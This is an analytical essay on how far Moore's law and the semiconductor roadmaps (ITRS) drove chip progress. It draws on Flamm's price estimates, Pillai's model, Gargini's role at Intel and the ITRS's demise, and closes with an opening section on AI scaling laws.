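The toolmakers had faced the same arithmetic with 300-millimetre wafers and had gone ahead, so that arithmetic can't be the whole explanation. But by the 2010s fewer leading-edge chipmakers were left to buy the new machines, and toolmakers were already spending heavily on EUV. Bigger wafers may also have been less necessary than the committee had feared. It wrote in 2001 that they would become urgent if lithography and design fell behind schedule, and in terms of density both stayed close to schedule.

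### What the successful forecasts had in common

The forecasts of density succeeded where engineers knew of at least one physical way to reach the goal, customers would pay for the result, and every company whose work was needed stood to gain. Smaller features met all three conditions. Engineers had several ways to print them, each transistor became cheaper, and toolmakers could sell new machines for each new node.

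Many customers wanted faster clock speeds, and processor makers would have profited from them, but nobody knew how to keep lowering the voltage or remove the extra heat at a reasonable price. The move to 450-millimetre wafers was probably feasible, but toolmakers had too little to gain from it. Chipmakers wanted EUV badly enough to wait for it, but the light source and mirrors took far longer than planned, so EUV did arrive, but later than forecast.

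Five cases are too few to establish a rule, especially one worked out after the results were known. A better test is whether anyone could have applied it in 2001. The roadmap itself contained warning signs about clock frequency. Its power figures started at the limit of air cooling and rose from there. The committee had also just become less optimistic about voltage, replacing the 1999 edition's forecast of 0.3 volts for 2014 with 0.4 volts for 2016. The problem with 450-millimetre wafers would have been harder to spot, because the roadmap's tables listed what each part of the industry had to deliver but not what each company could expect to earn from it.

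## How much of the progress the forecasts caused

Kenneth Flamm made the most specific estimate of how much the faster timetable was worth, though it covers only microprocessors in the late 1990s. He uses quality-adjusted prices, which account for improvements in what a chip does. If this year's processor costs the same as last year's but is twice as good, the quality-adjusted price has halved.

### Flamm's estimate

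According to Flamm (2009), in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, quality-adjusted microprocessor prices fell by 40 percent a year from 1991 to 1995 and by 62 percent a year from 1995 to 1999. He attributes roughly half of the late-1990s decline to cheaper manufacturing of the transistors in a given design, and the other half to everything else, including better designs. Within the manufacturing half, he attributes perhaps one-sixth to one-third to the arrival of new nodes every two years instead of every three. The faster nodes therefore account for between

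1/2 × 1/6 ≈ 8 percent and 1/2 × 1/3 ≈ 17 percent

of the whole decline.

The upper figure follows if each node halves the cost of a transistor. Over six years, three-year nodes would produce two halvings and two-year nodes would produce three, so a third of the halvings at the faster pace are extra. The lower figure would fit a speed-up that applied for only about half of the period.

These percentages made a substantial difference to prices because price declines compound. At the late-1990s rate, computing power that cost $1,000 in 1995 cost about $21 in 1999. Without the 8 to 17 percent of the decline that came from faster nodes (measured on a logarithmic scale), it would have cost between $29 and $40. Buyers in 1999 therefore paid roughly a quarter to a half less than they would have with three-year nodes. On the same scale, the faster nodes explain about 18 to 36 percent of the acceleration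 in the price decline from 40 to 62 percent a year.

In his 2004 paper, Flamm approached the question through costs. He added a term for clever design to his formula for the cost of a component, because DRAM chips had grown only about 1.4 times per generation instead of doubling. The table shows the annual fall in cost per component if components per chip quadruple with every node.

| Growth in chip area per node | Node every three years | Node every two years |
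|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 21% | 29% |
| Grows 1.4-fold, as in DRAM | 30% | 41% |
| Stays the same | 37% | 50% |

The DRAM row fits the period from 1974 to 1995 well. Prices of both memory chips and processors fell by about 30 percent a year in that period. But in the late 1990s both fell by more than 60 percent a year, which is faster than even the most generous assumption allows. Flamm concluded that much of the extra decline was temporary. He suggested swings in demand, stronger competition, shorter product lives, and products moving closer to the leading edge of manufacturing as possible causes.

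### What the estimate leaves out

Smaller transistors are faster as well as cheaper, and cheap transistors encourage engineers to try new designs. Flamm counts both benefits in the half of the decline that he doesn't attribute to manufacturing, so he thinks his figures understate the contribution of better manufacturing.

The estimate also covers only the effect of the faster nodes on prices, not what made the nodes faster. If the roadmap caused a share *r* of the speed-up, it contributed *r* times 8 to 17 percent to the price decline. If *r* were one half, that would be about 4 to 8 percent. Flamm gives no value for *r*, and he wrote in 2004 that it may be impossible to determine how far coordination mattered. He also raised the possibility that the announcement was enough by itself, which would make the roadmap a self-fulfilling forecast in the full sense. On this account, a large group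 of chipmakers published specific targets, which gave suppliers a credible reason to believe that the cycle was about to speed up, and as a result it did.

In his later papers, Flamm is a little more confident but does not quantify the roadmap's share. He concluded in *Causes and Economic Consequences of Diminishing Rates of Technical Innovation* (2014) that more public research money, the consortia and the roadmap together "played some role". In *Measuring Moore's Law* (2018), he wrote that explicit coordination "apparently succeeded" in raising the pace for over a decade. His wording is notably cautious given that he had helped to make the policy he was assessing.

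### Chips that did not need the new nodes

Flamm's price data allow a rough check. If two-year nodes were the main reason for the acceleration, prices should not have fallen much faster after 1995 for products that did not use the latest manufacturing. The last column shows the additional yearly change after 1995. For example, microprocessor prices fell an extra 36 percent a year, since (1 − 0.619) / (1 − 0.404) ≈ 0.64.

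| Product | Yearly price change, 1991–95 | Yearly price change, 1995–99 | Extra yearly change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microprocessors | −40% | −62% | −36% |
| DRAM | −8% | −53% | −50% |
| Power transistors | −1% | −10% | −10% |
| Small-signal transistors | 0% | −11% | −11% |
| Diodes and other single components | +4% | −9% | −13% |
| Digital bipolar chips (an older type) | +5% | −4% | −9% |

Diode makers don't need 180-nanometre lithography, yet diode prices went from rising to falling at 9 percent a year. Flamm takes the change across so many products as a sign that the manufacturing speed-up reached the whole industry. That is reasonable for memory and logic chips, but much less so for diodes and power transistors. Something else was apparently pushing down prices across the industry. If it affected processors as strongly as the last four products in the table, it explains about a quarter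 of the acceleration in processor price declines.

This comparison is imperfect because the older products may have benefited indirectly. When leading-edge firms replace their machines sooner, they also sell their used ones sooner, and a diode factory can buy them cheaply. Even so, the comparison makes it hard to attribute the whole acceleration to the node timetable, let alone to the roadmap.

### Profit margins

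A fall in profit margins can push down prices everywhere. Suppose a chip costs $50 to make and sells for $200, and a year later it costs $40 and sells for $120. The price has fallen by 40 percent but the cost by only 20 percent, because the seller now charges three times the cost instead of four.

Flamm includes any such change in the half that he does not attribute to manufacturing. He cites the economists Ana Aizcorbe, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, who argue that changes in margins may have been important. They used the accounts of Intel and the memory maker Micron to split the price per transistor into a markup and a cost. Memory prices fell faster after 1995, when manufacturers had added a lot of capacity, and a swing in margins explains most of the difference. Costs also fell faster, which is consistent with shorter cycles. But after 2001 prices fell more slowly although new nodes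 were still arriving every two years, so measuring technical progress by prices would have wrongly shown a slowdown.

The evidence on Intel's margins is mixed. *Why Are Semiconductor Prices Falling So Fast?* (Aizcorbe 2002) found that Intel's markup on microprocessors shrank substantially, and that nearly all the rest of the price decline came from better products. But Intel's company-wide profit margin was fairly steady in the late 1990s.

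Aizcorbe's result is compatible with Flamm's manufacturing half because the two economists measure different things. Flamm looks at the cost of making the same design on a newer process, which fell quickly. Intel mostly used each new process to put more transistors on a chip that cost about as much to make as the last one, rather than to sell the same design for less. An economist who looks at the cost per chip therefore sees almost no saving and a much better product, even though the improvement depended on cheaper transistors.

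The margin critique barely affects Flamm's figure of 8 to 17 percent, because he derived the manufacturing part from a cost model. It does more to weaken any argument that uses the sudden change in prices around 1995 as proof that the roadmap worked.

Economists also disagree about more recent prices. The official American index showed microprocessor prices falling very slowly after the mid-2000s. The World Economic Forum's *How fast are semiconductor prices falling?* (2015) summarises work by David Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, who concluded that the usual method, which follows the price of each model over time, did not suit these chips. From 2006, according to Newswise's *New Study Suggests That Rapid Innovation in Semiconductors Provides Hope*, Intel kept the price of each chip roughly constant over its life. If Intel sold a chip for $300 two years running and introduced one that was 40 percent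 faster at the same price, the usual method would record no change, although the price of a given amount of performance had fallen by 29 percent. When the three economists measured performance directly, they found that prices were still falling rapidly. Flamm disagrees, and sees signs that price declines really have slowed for Intel's processors, memory and contract-made chips.

### Was Intel catching up?

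It is possible to avoid the problem of margins by measuring performance instead of price. Pillai, in *A Model of Technological Progress in the Microprocessor Industry*, did this for 453 Intel processors. Their performance grew by 28 percent a year from 1971 to 1989, 50 percent from 1990 to 2000, and 23 percent from 2001 to 2008. In Pillai's model, the growth rate is

(1 + 2α) × λ × ln(1/δ).

Here λ is the number of improvements that equipment makers produce each year, δ is the factor by which each one shrinks a transistor, and α measures how well chip designers turn extra transistors into speed. δ hardly changed between the periods, so any acceleration had to come from λ or α.

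Pillai estimates that λ more than doubled around 1990, while better design contributed a factor of only 1.24. Equipment makers would then be responsible for most of the acceleration. But together these estimates imply that growth should have risen 2.6-fold, and it rose only 1.8-fold. Pillai suggests that memory makers were the first to use new equipment in the early years, so the true λ before 1990 may have been lower than his estimate. That would widen the gap, because a lower starting value makes the predicted acceleration larger. After 2000, λ stayed high but α collapsed, because heat forced designers to switch to several processors per chip.

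Intel's lateness is a serious problem for the model, because the estimate of λ relies on just 13 intervals between Intel's adoptions of new equipment. The average interval fell from 4.35 years before 1990 to about two years afterwards. Either toolmakers inventing faster or Intel buying sooner could explain the drop, and there is good evidence that Intel was buying sooner. Flamm explains that Intel fell behind in manufacturing after it left the memory business in 1985. The table shows how many years Intel lagged behind the memory makers at each node.

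| Node | Year Intel introduced it | Years behind memory makers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 nm | 1989 | 2 |
| 800 nm | 1991 | 3 |
| 350 nm | 1995 | 1 |
| 250 nm | 1997 | 0 |

By these dates, the memory makers took nine years to get from 800 to 250 nanometres, and Intel took six. That range covers three nodes, so the memory makers were still on a three-year cycle while Intel was on a two-year one. Intel could go faster because it was moving to processes that other companies already had in production. Part of the acceleration in processors was therefore Intel catching up, which it would have had good reason to do even without a roadmap.

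From 1997, Intel had no competitor to catch up with, yet it stayed on a roughly two-year cycle until 2014. Suppliers must have been developing new equipment faster than before, and this is the period in which the roadmap is most likely to have helped. Pillai mentions coordination through SEMATECH as a possible cause but doesn't reach a conclusion. The early roadmaps had forecast a three-year cycle, so if they helped, it was by making a faster pace possible or giving firms a date to beat.

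Pillai rejects another candidate, the internet boom, because in his model higher demand changes how often Intel buys new equipment but not the long-run growth of performance. However, the model takes the toolmakers' pace as given. Toolmakers that expect to sell more machines can hire more engineers, so a boom in demand for chips could well have caused the higher λ.

### Technologies without a roadmap

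Many technologies have become steadily cheaper without an equivalent of Moore's law to guide them. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright observed that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubled. This relationship is called an experience curve:

cost = *a* × (total production to date)^(−*b*).

If total production grows exponentially, cost falls exponentially too. If each doubling of total output cuts cost by 20 percent, a product whose total output doubles every year gets 20 percent cheaper each year, and one whose total output doubles every two years gets about 11 percent cheaper each year. A plot of cost against time would then look like Moore's law even if nobody had forecast anything.

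*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy et al., 2013) tested both patterns on 62 technologies by using the data available at various past dates to forecast what came next. Wright's curve gave the best forecasts, but a simple exponential trend over time was almost as good because production tended to grow exponentially. *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2016) treated the costs of 53 technologies as random movements around exponential trends and found that one formula described the size of the forecast errors fairly well across all of them.

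Their examples include industrial chemicals, whose makers had no joint timetable like the chip roadmaps. Solar panels are a more useful comparison because they are also made of silicon. Their cost fell by about 10 percent a year for three decades before the industry published its first international roadmap in 2010. DNA sequencing is harder to classify because American public funders gave grants towards a "$1,000 genome", a target but not a schedule for a whole supply chain.

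These cases make it very unlikely that chips needed a roadmap to improve exponentially, but they are much weaker evidence about how much a roadmap affected the rate. Chips improved far faster than solar panels, and the physics of shrinking transistors may explain the difference even if forecasts had no effect. An experience curve doesn't identify a cause either, because growing output can reduce costs, but falling prices also increase sales. Firms may also build factories because they expect costs to fall along the curve, so the curve could be partly self-fulfilling too.

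For processors, ordinary learning in the factory cannot explain the acceleration. Workers get better at making a given chip, and yields rise, but the learning starts over with the next design. Pillai cites a finding that the cost of making a processor, averaged over its lifetime, rose by 3.7 percent from 1993 to 1999. The gains came from new equipment that put more on each chip.

### Progress before the forecasts

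The cost of computing fell steeply for about twenty years before Moore's 1965 article, as engineers replaced mechanical parts with relays, then valves, and then transistors. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, compared machines by the calculations they could perform and found a sharp break in the trend around the Second World War. Moore's forecast cannot have caused this earlier fall. But the fall does not show that integrated circuits would have improved at the same rate without the forecast, because each earlier step was a change to a new kind of device, whereas Moore's law describes repeated improvement of one kind.

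The decades after 1965 are a better test, since Moore changed his forecast halfway through. His 1965 article had the cost per component falling to a tenth in five years, or 37 percent a year. In 1975 he predicted that the growth in components would slow down. The figures that Flamm collected show what prices did:

| Period | DRAM, yearly fall in price | Microprocessors, yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|
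| 1975–85 | 40% | 38% |
| 1985–94 | 20% | 27% |

For ten years after Moore forecast slower growth, prices kept falling at about the rate implied by his first article. The decline slowed in the following decade. Moore was forecasting component counts, not prices, so this doesn't refute him, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that his published numbers governed the industry's economic progress. Flamm suggests that Japanese manufacturers had found cheaper ways to process wafers, partly through government-supported research programmes.

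The 1975–85 figures are also evidence against the roadmaps being essential, since prices fell by nearly 40 percent a year without one. Moore's law may still have played a part. Flamm believes that companies in this period already planned around something like its timetable, but Lécuyer found that most American chipmakers did not use it to set product dates.

### Who paid for the progress, and why

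Moore's law lasted because firms spent more and more to keep it going. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) calculated that doubling chip density every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. The paper's simple model assumes that progress is proportional to the number of researchers, so if the industry had kept its research effort at the early-1970s level, a doubling would eventually have taken about 36 years instead of two.

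This is strong evidence against the view that chips followed a natural trajectory, if that means one that needed no growing effort. Someone had to decide each year to pay for that effort. Managers could have been more willing to do so if a shared forecast led them to expect that the next node would arrive and that their competitors would have it, but they also had other reasons to spend.

One cause of the progress besides the forecasts was a growing market. According to Flamm, chip manufacturing rose from 0.13 percent of American GDP in 1975 to 0.77 percent in 1997, almost a sixfold increase. An industry whose sales grow that fast can hire many more researchers even if no one uses a forecast.

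Firms also profited directly from smaller transistors. The Shape of Code blog post *Moore's law was a socially constructed project* reproduces estimates of what a contract manufacturer charges at each node. Between the 90- and 65-nanometre nodes, the price of a processed wafer rose by 17 percent, but the wafer could hold twice as many copies of the same chip, so each copy cost 41 percent less. Firms would have wanted that saving even if Moore had never made his forecast. Between the 7- and 5-nanometre nodes, the price per chip rose slightly, from $233 to $238, so by 2020 firms needed another reason to move to the smaller node, such as speed or lower power use.

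The blog post's title nevertheless credits the law to coordination among many companies. This is compatible with chipmakers wanting smaller transistors for their own reasons, since a chipmaker may still be unable to get them until a dozen suppliers are ready. Bloom and colleagues' figures can't separate these influences because they measure how much effort the industry paid for, not why.

### Direction, timing and rate

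The forecasts probably had very little effect on the general direction of progress. Smaller transistors were cheaper and faster, and customers wanted cheaper, faster chips, so firms would have pursued them anyway. This is the most certain of the three findings. The roadmaps did influence narrower choices, including the move to 300-millimetre wafers.

The roadmap probably affected the timing of progress, though the evidence supports only moderate confidence. Toolmakers scheduled work around published dates before they had orders, and the two-year cycle continued long after Intel had caught up. If the roadmap had caused the entire speed-up, its contribution to microprocessor prices in the late 1990s would be Flamm's 8 to 17 percent. But competition, demand and Intel's recovery probably caused part of the speed-up, so the roadmap's direct share was probably well below that, perhaps a few percent.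 Including the gains in speed that Flamm leaves out would raise the figure somewhat.

The forecasts' effect on the long-run rate of progress is the least certain. Prices had fallen by about 30 percent a year for two decades before the two-year cycle, so the roadmaps can't explain most of the trend. Nobody can measure the effect of the looser belief, common among chip executives even before 1965, that circuits would keep getting bigger and cheaper. The industry always held that belief, so there is no period without it for comparison.

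A small effect on timing could still add up. The industry took nine steps from the 350-nanometre node of 1995 to the 14-nanometre node of 2014. At the old pace of one step every three years, it would have reached 14 nanometres in 2022, eight years later. If coordination accounted for a quarter of those eight years, it brought that node forward by two years.

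## What the coordination cost and how it ended

Chip buyers gained from the faster timetable, but some chipmakers could not afford to keep up, and researchers whose ideas lay outside the roadmap had trouble getting funding. The people who chose the roadmap's numbers could also influence their competitors' plans, and from the late 1990s the most important of these people worked for Intel.

### Who set the numbers

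Paolo Gargini, Intel's director of technology strategy, chaired the ITRS from 1998 until it closed and sat on SEMATECH's board until 2012, the year he left Intel. Lécuyer argues in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* that Moore and his closest associates established the roadmaps to set the direction and pace of innovation, and that Intel became considerably more competitive by managing them skilfully.

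The Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Paolo Gargini* (2012) gives this some support. Gargini says that after Intel gave up DRAM, he and his colleagues worried that Japanese firms would copy its processors and make them on better equipment. New memory chips arrived every three years "like a law of nature", so they decided to try a two-year cycle, expecting it to confuse competitors who planned systematically. They also changed how Intel moved a process into production. Its factories had been free to replace the equipment that the development engineers used, which added about a year. After the change, the development engineers chose the equipment and raised the yield, and the factories copied the result exactly.

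Gargini estimated that by 1998 or 1999 logic chips had been on a two-year cycle for ten years. The 1992 and 1994 roadmaps kept to a three-year cycle, so Intel was already working to a faster schedule than it had helped publish. This weakens the case that coordination caused the speed-up, because Flamm traces the two-year goal to SEMATECH's 1992 strategy and Intel's decision apparently came first. Intel introduced its 1,000-nanometre process in 1989 and its 800-nanometre process in 1991, which fits Gargini's account, but he was explaining Intel's motive more than twenty years later.

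He joined the roadmap in 1993, after Craig Barrett, a senior Intel executive, told him to bring it closer to what was happening in the industry. One error he found was that the committee used a memory chip's area at its introduction, although manufacturers typically cut that area by 30 percent within six months and by another 30 percent in the next six. The chip they made in volume was therefore about half the original size (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49).

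This mattered because the committee used chip area to work out how clean the factories had to be. If *D* is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre and *A* is the area of a chip, the share of chips that work is roughly e^(−*DA*). For 80 percent of them to work, *DA* must be about 0.22. A chip of 3.2 square centimetres, the size in the 1992 table for 1998, then allows 0.07 defects per square centimetre, while a chip of 1.57 square centimetres allows 0.14. Suppliers who believed the table would have paid to make their machines twice as clean as necessary.

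Correcting such an error helped everyone, so it is hard to tell how much Gargini was serving Intel. When work on the 1997 edition began, he and a colleague, Alan Allan, handed out a 60-page booklet of inconsistencies. It caused an uproar, and the chairman, Owen Williams, then asked Gargini to be his deputy.

The 450-millimetre wafer is better evidence of Gargini's power. He told the Computer History Museum that he put the figure into the 2001 roadmap when nobody was watching. Most people expected the next wafer to measure 400 millimetres, but that would have had only 1.78 times the area of a 300-millimetre one, and he wanted the usual gain of 2.25 times. When people at a trade show in 2004 asked where the number had come from, he pointed to three years of published roadmaps and told them that it was "already decided". As chairman, he could turn a suggestion into a target largely by publishing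 it, but he could not make toolmakers pay for it, and the industry eventually gave up on the larger wafer.

Gargini also had a strategic reason for making the roadmap international. He had learned that Japanese companies were planning their own roadmap. He thought two conflicting schedules would confuse the whole industry, so he decided to bring his rivals into a joint one. The American trade association made the proposal through the World Semiconductor Council, where the Japanese would find it awkward to refuse. Delegates arrived at the first meeting, in July 1998, wondering whether it was a "secret SEMATECH scam". They changed about half of the tables in the 1997 edition, which suggests that Intel's figures were open to challenge.

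Flamm describes the same institution as a joint undertaking. He infers from the continuing support of chipmakers around the world that they believed close coordination with suppliers was speeding up innovation. That seems right, if incomplete, since Intel's competitors would hardly have kept sending engineers for more than fifteen years to meetings that helped only Intel. Gargini described his role modestly, telling a conference that he was "just the conductor" and did not claim to play any of the instruments (McLellan, 2017, *The Gargini Roadmap for Semiconductors*).

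Lécuyer and Flamm could both be right, because a schedule can help everyone and help one firm most. Disputes are more informative because they show whether Intel got its way. In 1998 and 1999, Japanese delegates wanted to keep the three-year cycle for memory, while logic chips were on a two-year cycle. The committee never settled the argument and published separate cycles for memory and logic. Memory makers later moved to doubling every two years on their own, because quadrupling every three had made their new chips too large. Intel seems to have strongly influenced the roadmap's numbers but had much less influence over what other companies did.

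Intel could still have gained from a faster cycle, even one it shared with its rivals. Suppose, using invented figures, that each new process costs $1 billion to develop and a small chipmaker can set aside $400 million a year for it. The firm has $1.2 billion for each process on a three-year cycle, which is enough, but only $800 million on a two-year cycle. A chipmaker five times as large can afford either. The faster cycle therefore removes the smaller firm from the leading edge even if both get the same machines on the same day. Rising development costs would have driven out some firms at any pace.

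### One path for the whole industry

The 1992 roadmap covered only CMOS, the mainstream silicon technology. Chipmakers that bought the same machines to reach the same dimensions by the same dates ended up with very similar processes, and some developed their processes together. By the mid-2000s, according to Flamm, Toshiba, Sony, Samsung, Infineon, Chartered and AMD were sending engineers to work on joint development at IBM's facilities in New York.

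The industry had a good economic reason to use a single process. Suppose a machine costs $1 billion to develop and chipmakers will buy 200. If they all use the same process, the price of each machine has to cover $5 million of the development cost. If they split evenly between two processes that need different machines, toolmakers have to develop both, and that share rises to $10 million. Variety would therefore have made chips more expensive. Gargini argued that the industry could have only one winner at each step, because so many kinds of equipment and material had to work together.

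Coordination meant that everyone might choose the wrong technology together. Around 2001, lithography experts needed a successor to 193-nanometre light, and EUV was years away. They chose 157-nanometre light, which required calcium fluoride lenses. Calcium fluoride bends light differently depending on the light's polarisation, and most experts believed the resulting error would be two or three nanometres. The American standards laboratory measured it at twelve, which was unacceptable, and the cost of correcting it rose sharply.

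Toolmakers went back to 193-nanometre light and put water between the lens and the wafer. The smallest feature a machine can print is proportional to the wavelength divided by the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The aperture can't exceed 1 in air, but with water it reached 1.35. Since 193/1.35 ≈ 143, the old wavelength in water could print finer patterns than 157-nanometre light ever could in air.

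Gargini called the episode a "constructive failure" because it showed everyone the gap to fill before EUV, and because toolmakers had built only two or three of the 157-nanometre machines. He was defending his own committee, but he has a point. The shared plan spread the mistake across the industry, but it probably also helped companies notice it and change course together.

The effect on academic research is harder to judge. The roadmap influenced which university proposals the industry funded, and academics working outside it had little chance of getting that money. Cyrus Mody goes further, arguing in *The Long Arm of Moore's Law* (2016) that the semiconductor industry helped push American science in general towards short-term, commercial work.

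In Gargini's best example of the roadmap's influence on academics, it did some good. A thin layer of silicon oxide insulates a transistor's gate, the part that switches it on and off. The 1994 roadmap assumed that gates would use the existing material until 2010. In 1997 Gargini counted the oxide in single layers of molecules, found seven or eight, and warned that by 2005 there would be only one. (His arithmetic was loose. At the rate he gave, about one layer removed every two years, three or four would have been left.) He told university researchers that the industry would need new materials by the middle of the 2000s. They had expected to have until 2010, and he remembered them as terrified. Many of them started work on the problem, and the new materials went into production in 2007.

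The committee eventually began to consider alternatives to CMOS. In the early 2000s it set up a group on emerging research devices, which brought in physicists and materials scientists who had never taken part before. In 2005 six companies agreed to put up the first $1 million for university research on such devices, alongside government money. That was very little to spend on possible successors to CMOS, given that SEMATECH's original budget had been $200 million a year.

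Other technical approaches survived because someone outside the committees funded them. Imec, a Belgian research centre, let companies choose which projects to join. McLellan reports that Gargini credits this freedom for imec getting the new gate materials working by 2007, when SEMATECH had not. In Gargini's view, companies at SEMATECH had worried too much about helping their competitors.

EUV survived partly because Intel wanted a bargaining chip. In 1995 the company learned that Mitsubishi had designed a factory around X-ray lithography, and Gargini's boss thought he might have to negotiate for patents. Intel had a $1 million EUV programme at the American national laboratories, which Gargini did not expect to produce results until 2010. When the government decided to end its own support in 1996, Intel put in $40 million, and other American chipmakers joined the following year. The X-ray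 programmes faded, leaving EUV as the only option. A central planner choosing the most promising technology in 1995 might well have chosen X-rays.

Sara Hooker describes a less direct harm in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). She argues that research ideas often succeed because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better than the alternatives. When ordinary processors were improving quickly and predictably, few people would pay for a specialised chip. If ordinary processors doubled in speed every eighteen months, a chip that was four times as fast but took three years to develop would have no advantage left by the time it was ready. Neural networks need many simple calculations at once, which ordinary processors do badly, so research on them was held back until researchers could use graphics chips designed for video games. This delay came from rapid progress itself,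 so the roadmap is responsible only for whatever part of that progress it caused.

Nobody can say what the industry lost by neglecting other devices, because nobody knows which of them would have worked. IEEE's *System and Architecture* (2016), part of the roadmap that replaced the ITRS, covers quantum devices and circuits modelled on the brain, and calls this a significant broadening of the earlier search. Ten years later, none of these has replaced silicon transistors in ordinary computers, which is mild evidence that the old roadmap was not holding back an obviously better technology. The evidence is only mild because silicon had a head start of several decades of investment, and McLellan, citing engineers who were probably from IBM, says a technology takes ten years to go from academic success to mass production.

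### Why nobody slowed down

A two-year cycle gave chipmakers less time to earn back their development costs. Suppose a process costs $2 billion to develop and brings in $1.2 billion a year until the next one replaces it. If that happens after three years, the firm makes $1.6 billion after development costs, or about $530 million a year. If it happens after two, the firm makes $400 million, or $200 million a year. People in the industry therefore kept calling for a return to a three-year cycle.

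The calls failed because chipmakers were in the kind of race described earlier, in which no firm could safely slow down alone. Publishing a slower schedule did not help, because a chipmaker that believed its rivals would wait three years could get ahead of them by taking two. A more credible forecast therefore gave each firm more reason to beat it.

A firm also couldn't easily have checked whether its rivals were slowing down, since they developed new processes for years before selling chips made with them. A formal agreement might have helped, but competitors who agreed to delay better products to raise profits would have struggled to defend themselves in an antitrust case. The law that protected the roadmap was meant to encourage joint research.

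Even Moore could not persuade his own company to expect a slower pace. Gargini remembered him saying in the 1990s that doubling every two years had to end, and that nobody could make 300-millimetre wafers pure enough. Gargini would reply, "But we've got to try anyway, Gordon."

Intel eventually slowed down, mostly against its will. After introducing its 14-nanometre process in 2014, it had planned to double transistor density again soon afterwards with a 10-nanometre process. In 2016 MIT Technology Review reported that Intel had delayed the new process from 2016 to late 2017 and had decided to leave more time between later generations. Samsung and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for other firms, were pressing for a faster pace than Intel wanted. Intel's process arrived about four years late, when TSMC was already selling chips of similar density.

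The delay had more to do with engineering than with any decision to slow down. Intel had tried to make its transistors 2.7 times as dense in one step, without EUV. The American memory makers had made much the same mistake with the 64K chip, and they too had lost the lead to competitors with less ambitious designs. The pace of the leading edge no longer depended on Intel. Lécuyer dates the end of Intel's dominance to the mid-2010s, about the same time as the roadmap ended.

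### The end of the ITRS

By 2017 a new leading-edge factory cost about $10 billion. McLellan estimates that it lost value at around $50 a second, or $1.6 billion a year. To cover this, a factory that processes 600,000 wafers a year has to add about $2,600 to the price of each one, and a factory that processes 150,000 has to add $10,500. So only firms with enormous sales could afford to stay at the leading edge. People in the industry joked that the number of companies would shrink with each generation, from seven at 7 nanometres to five at 5 nanometres.

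SemiWiki, a semiconductor news site, counted 19 companies developing leading-edge factories in 2001 and four in 2016: Intel, TSMC, Samsung and GlobalFoundries. *The End of More* (Blank, 2018) describes how GlobalFoundries gave up its 7-nanometre process in 2018. That left TSMC and Samsung as the only firms making the most advanced chips for other companies.

A shared roadmap is much less useful to four firms than to nineteen. In Fanatical Futurist's *The Death and Rebirth of Moore's Law* (2016), Flamm gives the example of a process that needs forty kinds of equipment and stops if even one is not ready. With one supplier for each kind, nineteen chipmakers would need 760 conversations to agree on dates. Four would need 160, and each is large enough to get a supplier's full attention. According to Fudzilla, a technology news site, the remaining companies could talk directly to their suppliers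 and did not want to tell their rivals what they were doing. Fudzilla also reported that firms that design or buy chips were increasingly setting the requirements for new generations, and that many of them cared about a whole phone or data centre rather than the size of a transistor.

The committee tried to adapt by replacing its seventeen working groups with seven teams for the last edition, and by starting from what complete systems would need and working back to the chip. But the Semiconductor Industry Association then told the participants that it would stop funding the work, according to Semiconductor Digest's *New roadmap, new strategy*. In May 2016 the IEEE announced a successor, again under Gargini, and in July the association released the final ITRS.

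In that final edition, the committee predicted that by 2021 it would no longer make economic sense to shrink transistors, as MIT Technology Review's *Chip Makers Admit Transistors Are About to Stop Shrinking* (2016) explains. Physics Today's *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (2016) adds that manufacturers would probably keep raising density by stacking transistors vertically. The forecast that shrinking would end was not self-fulfilling. Companies kept paying for smaller transistors because each still wanted to be ahead of the others, even though the committee had predicted that they would all stop. Transistors kept shrinking after 2021, although more slowly.

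### Planning since 2016

No single document has replaced the ITRS. The IRDS continues its methods and, according to IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS™) 2020 Edition* (2020), extends them to data centres, communications and quantum computing. The first IRDS edition was only slightly more optimistic than the final ITRS. IEEE (2016) expected dimensions to shrink more slowly and level off around 2024, with EUV lithography helping to delay this by controlling costs.

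The Semiconductor Research Corporation published a roadmap in 2023, and much of it covers packaging, or ways of combining several chips so closely that they work almost as one. Its purpose is closer to that of the old roadmaps, because chips from different companies have to fit together and no firm can set all the standards alone. Imec publishes a schedule of future transistor generations, and the 2022 version ran to 2036. The schedule can be more than a forecast, because chipmakers and toolmakers develop some of those generations in imec's laboratories.

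Customers plan around the dates that manufacturers set. TSMC began volume production of its 7-nanometre generation in 2018, its 5-nanometre generation in 2020, its 3-nanometre generation at the end of 2022 and its 2-nanometre generation at the end of 2025. The gaps are about two years, then two and a half, then three. In April 2025 the company scheduled its next full generation for 2028, again about three years later. After two decades of failed calls for a three-year cycle, the industry's leader has adopted one without any agreement. Each generation also improves on the last by less than it used to. A new generation once doubled density, but TSMC advertised its 2-nanometre chips as at least 15 percent denser than the previous generation.

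Intel's trouble with 10 nanometres began while the ITRS still existed, and the physical problems have become much harder, so the end of the roadmap does not explain this slowdown. Progress has continued without an industry-wide schedule, and the remaining firms have stayed surprisingly close together. Samsung and Intel, like TSMC, brought 2-nanometre-class processes into production in 2025. All three buy their EUV machines from the Dutch company ASML, the only maker, so ASML's delivery dates now provide some of the coordination that once required hundreds of engineers and a published table.

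## Forecasts that AI companies already plan around

AI developers use published trends when they decide what to build, and some have announced dates by which their systems will have certain abilities, but they have never written a joint roadmap like the chip industry's. The trend most like Moore's law is the scaling law, a formula for how much a model improves as its developer spends more on training.

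### Scaling laws

A language model first learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text, a stage that developers call pretraining. Its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Better prediction means lower loss. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then working with OpenAI, found that loss falls as a power of the amount of computation used in training, or compute. A common form of the law is

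*L*(*C*) = *E* + *a* · *C*^(−*b*),

where *C* is compute, *E* is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and researchers estimate *a* and *b* from experiments. Kaplan's group found an exponent of about 0.05. At that value, ten times the compute cuts the removable part of the loss by about 11 percent, since 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89.

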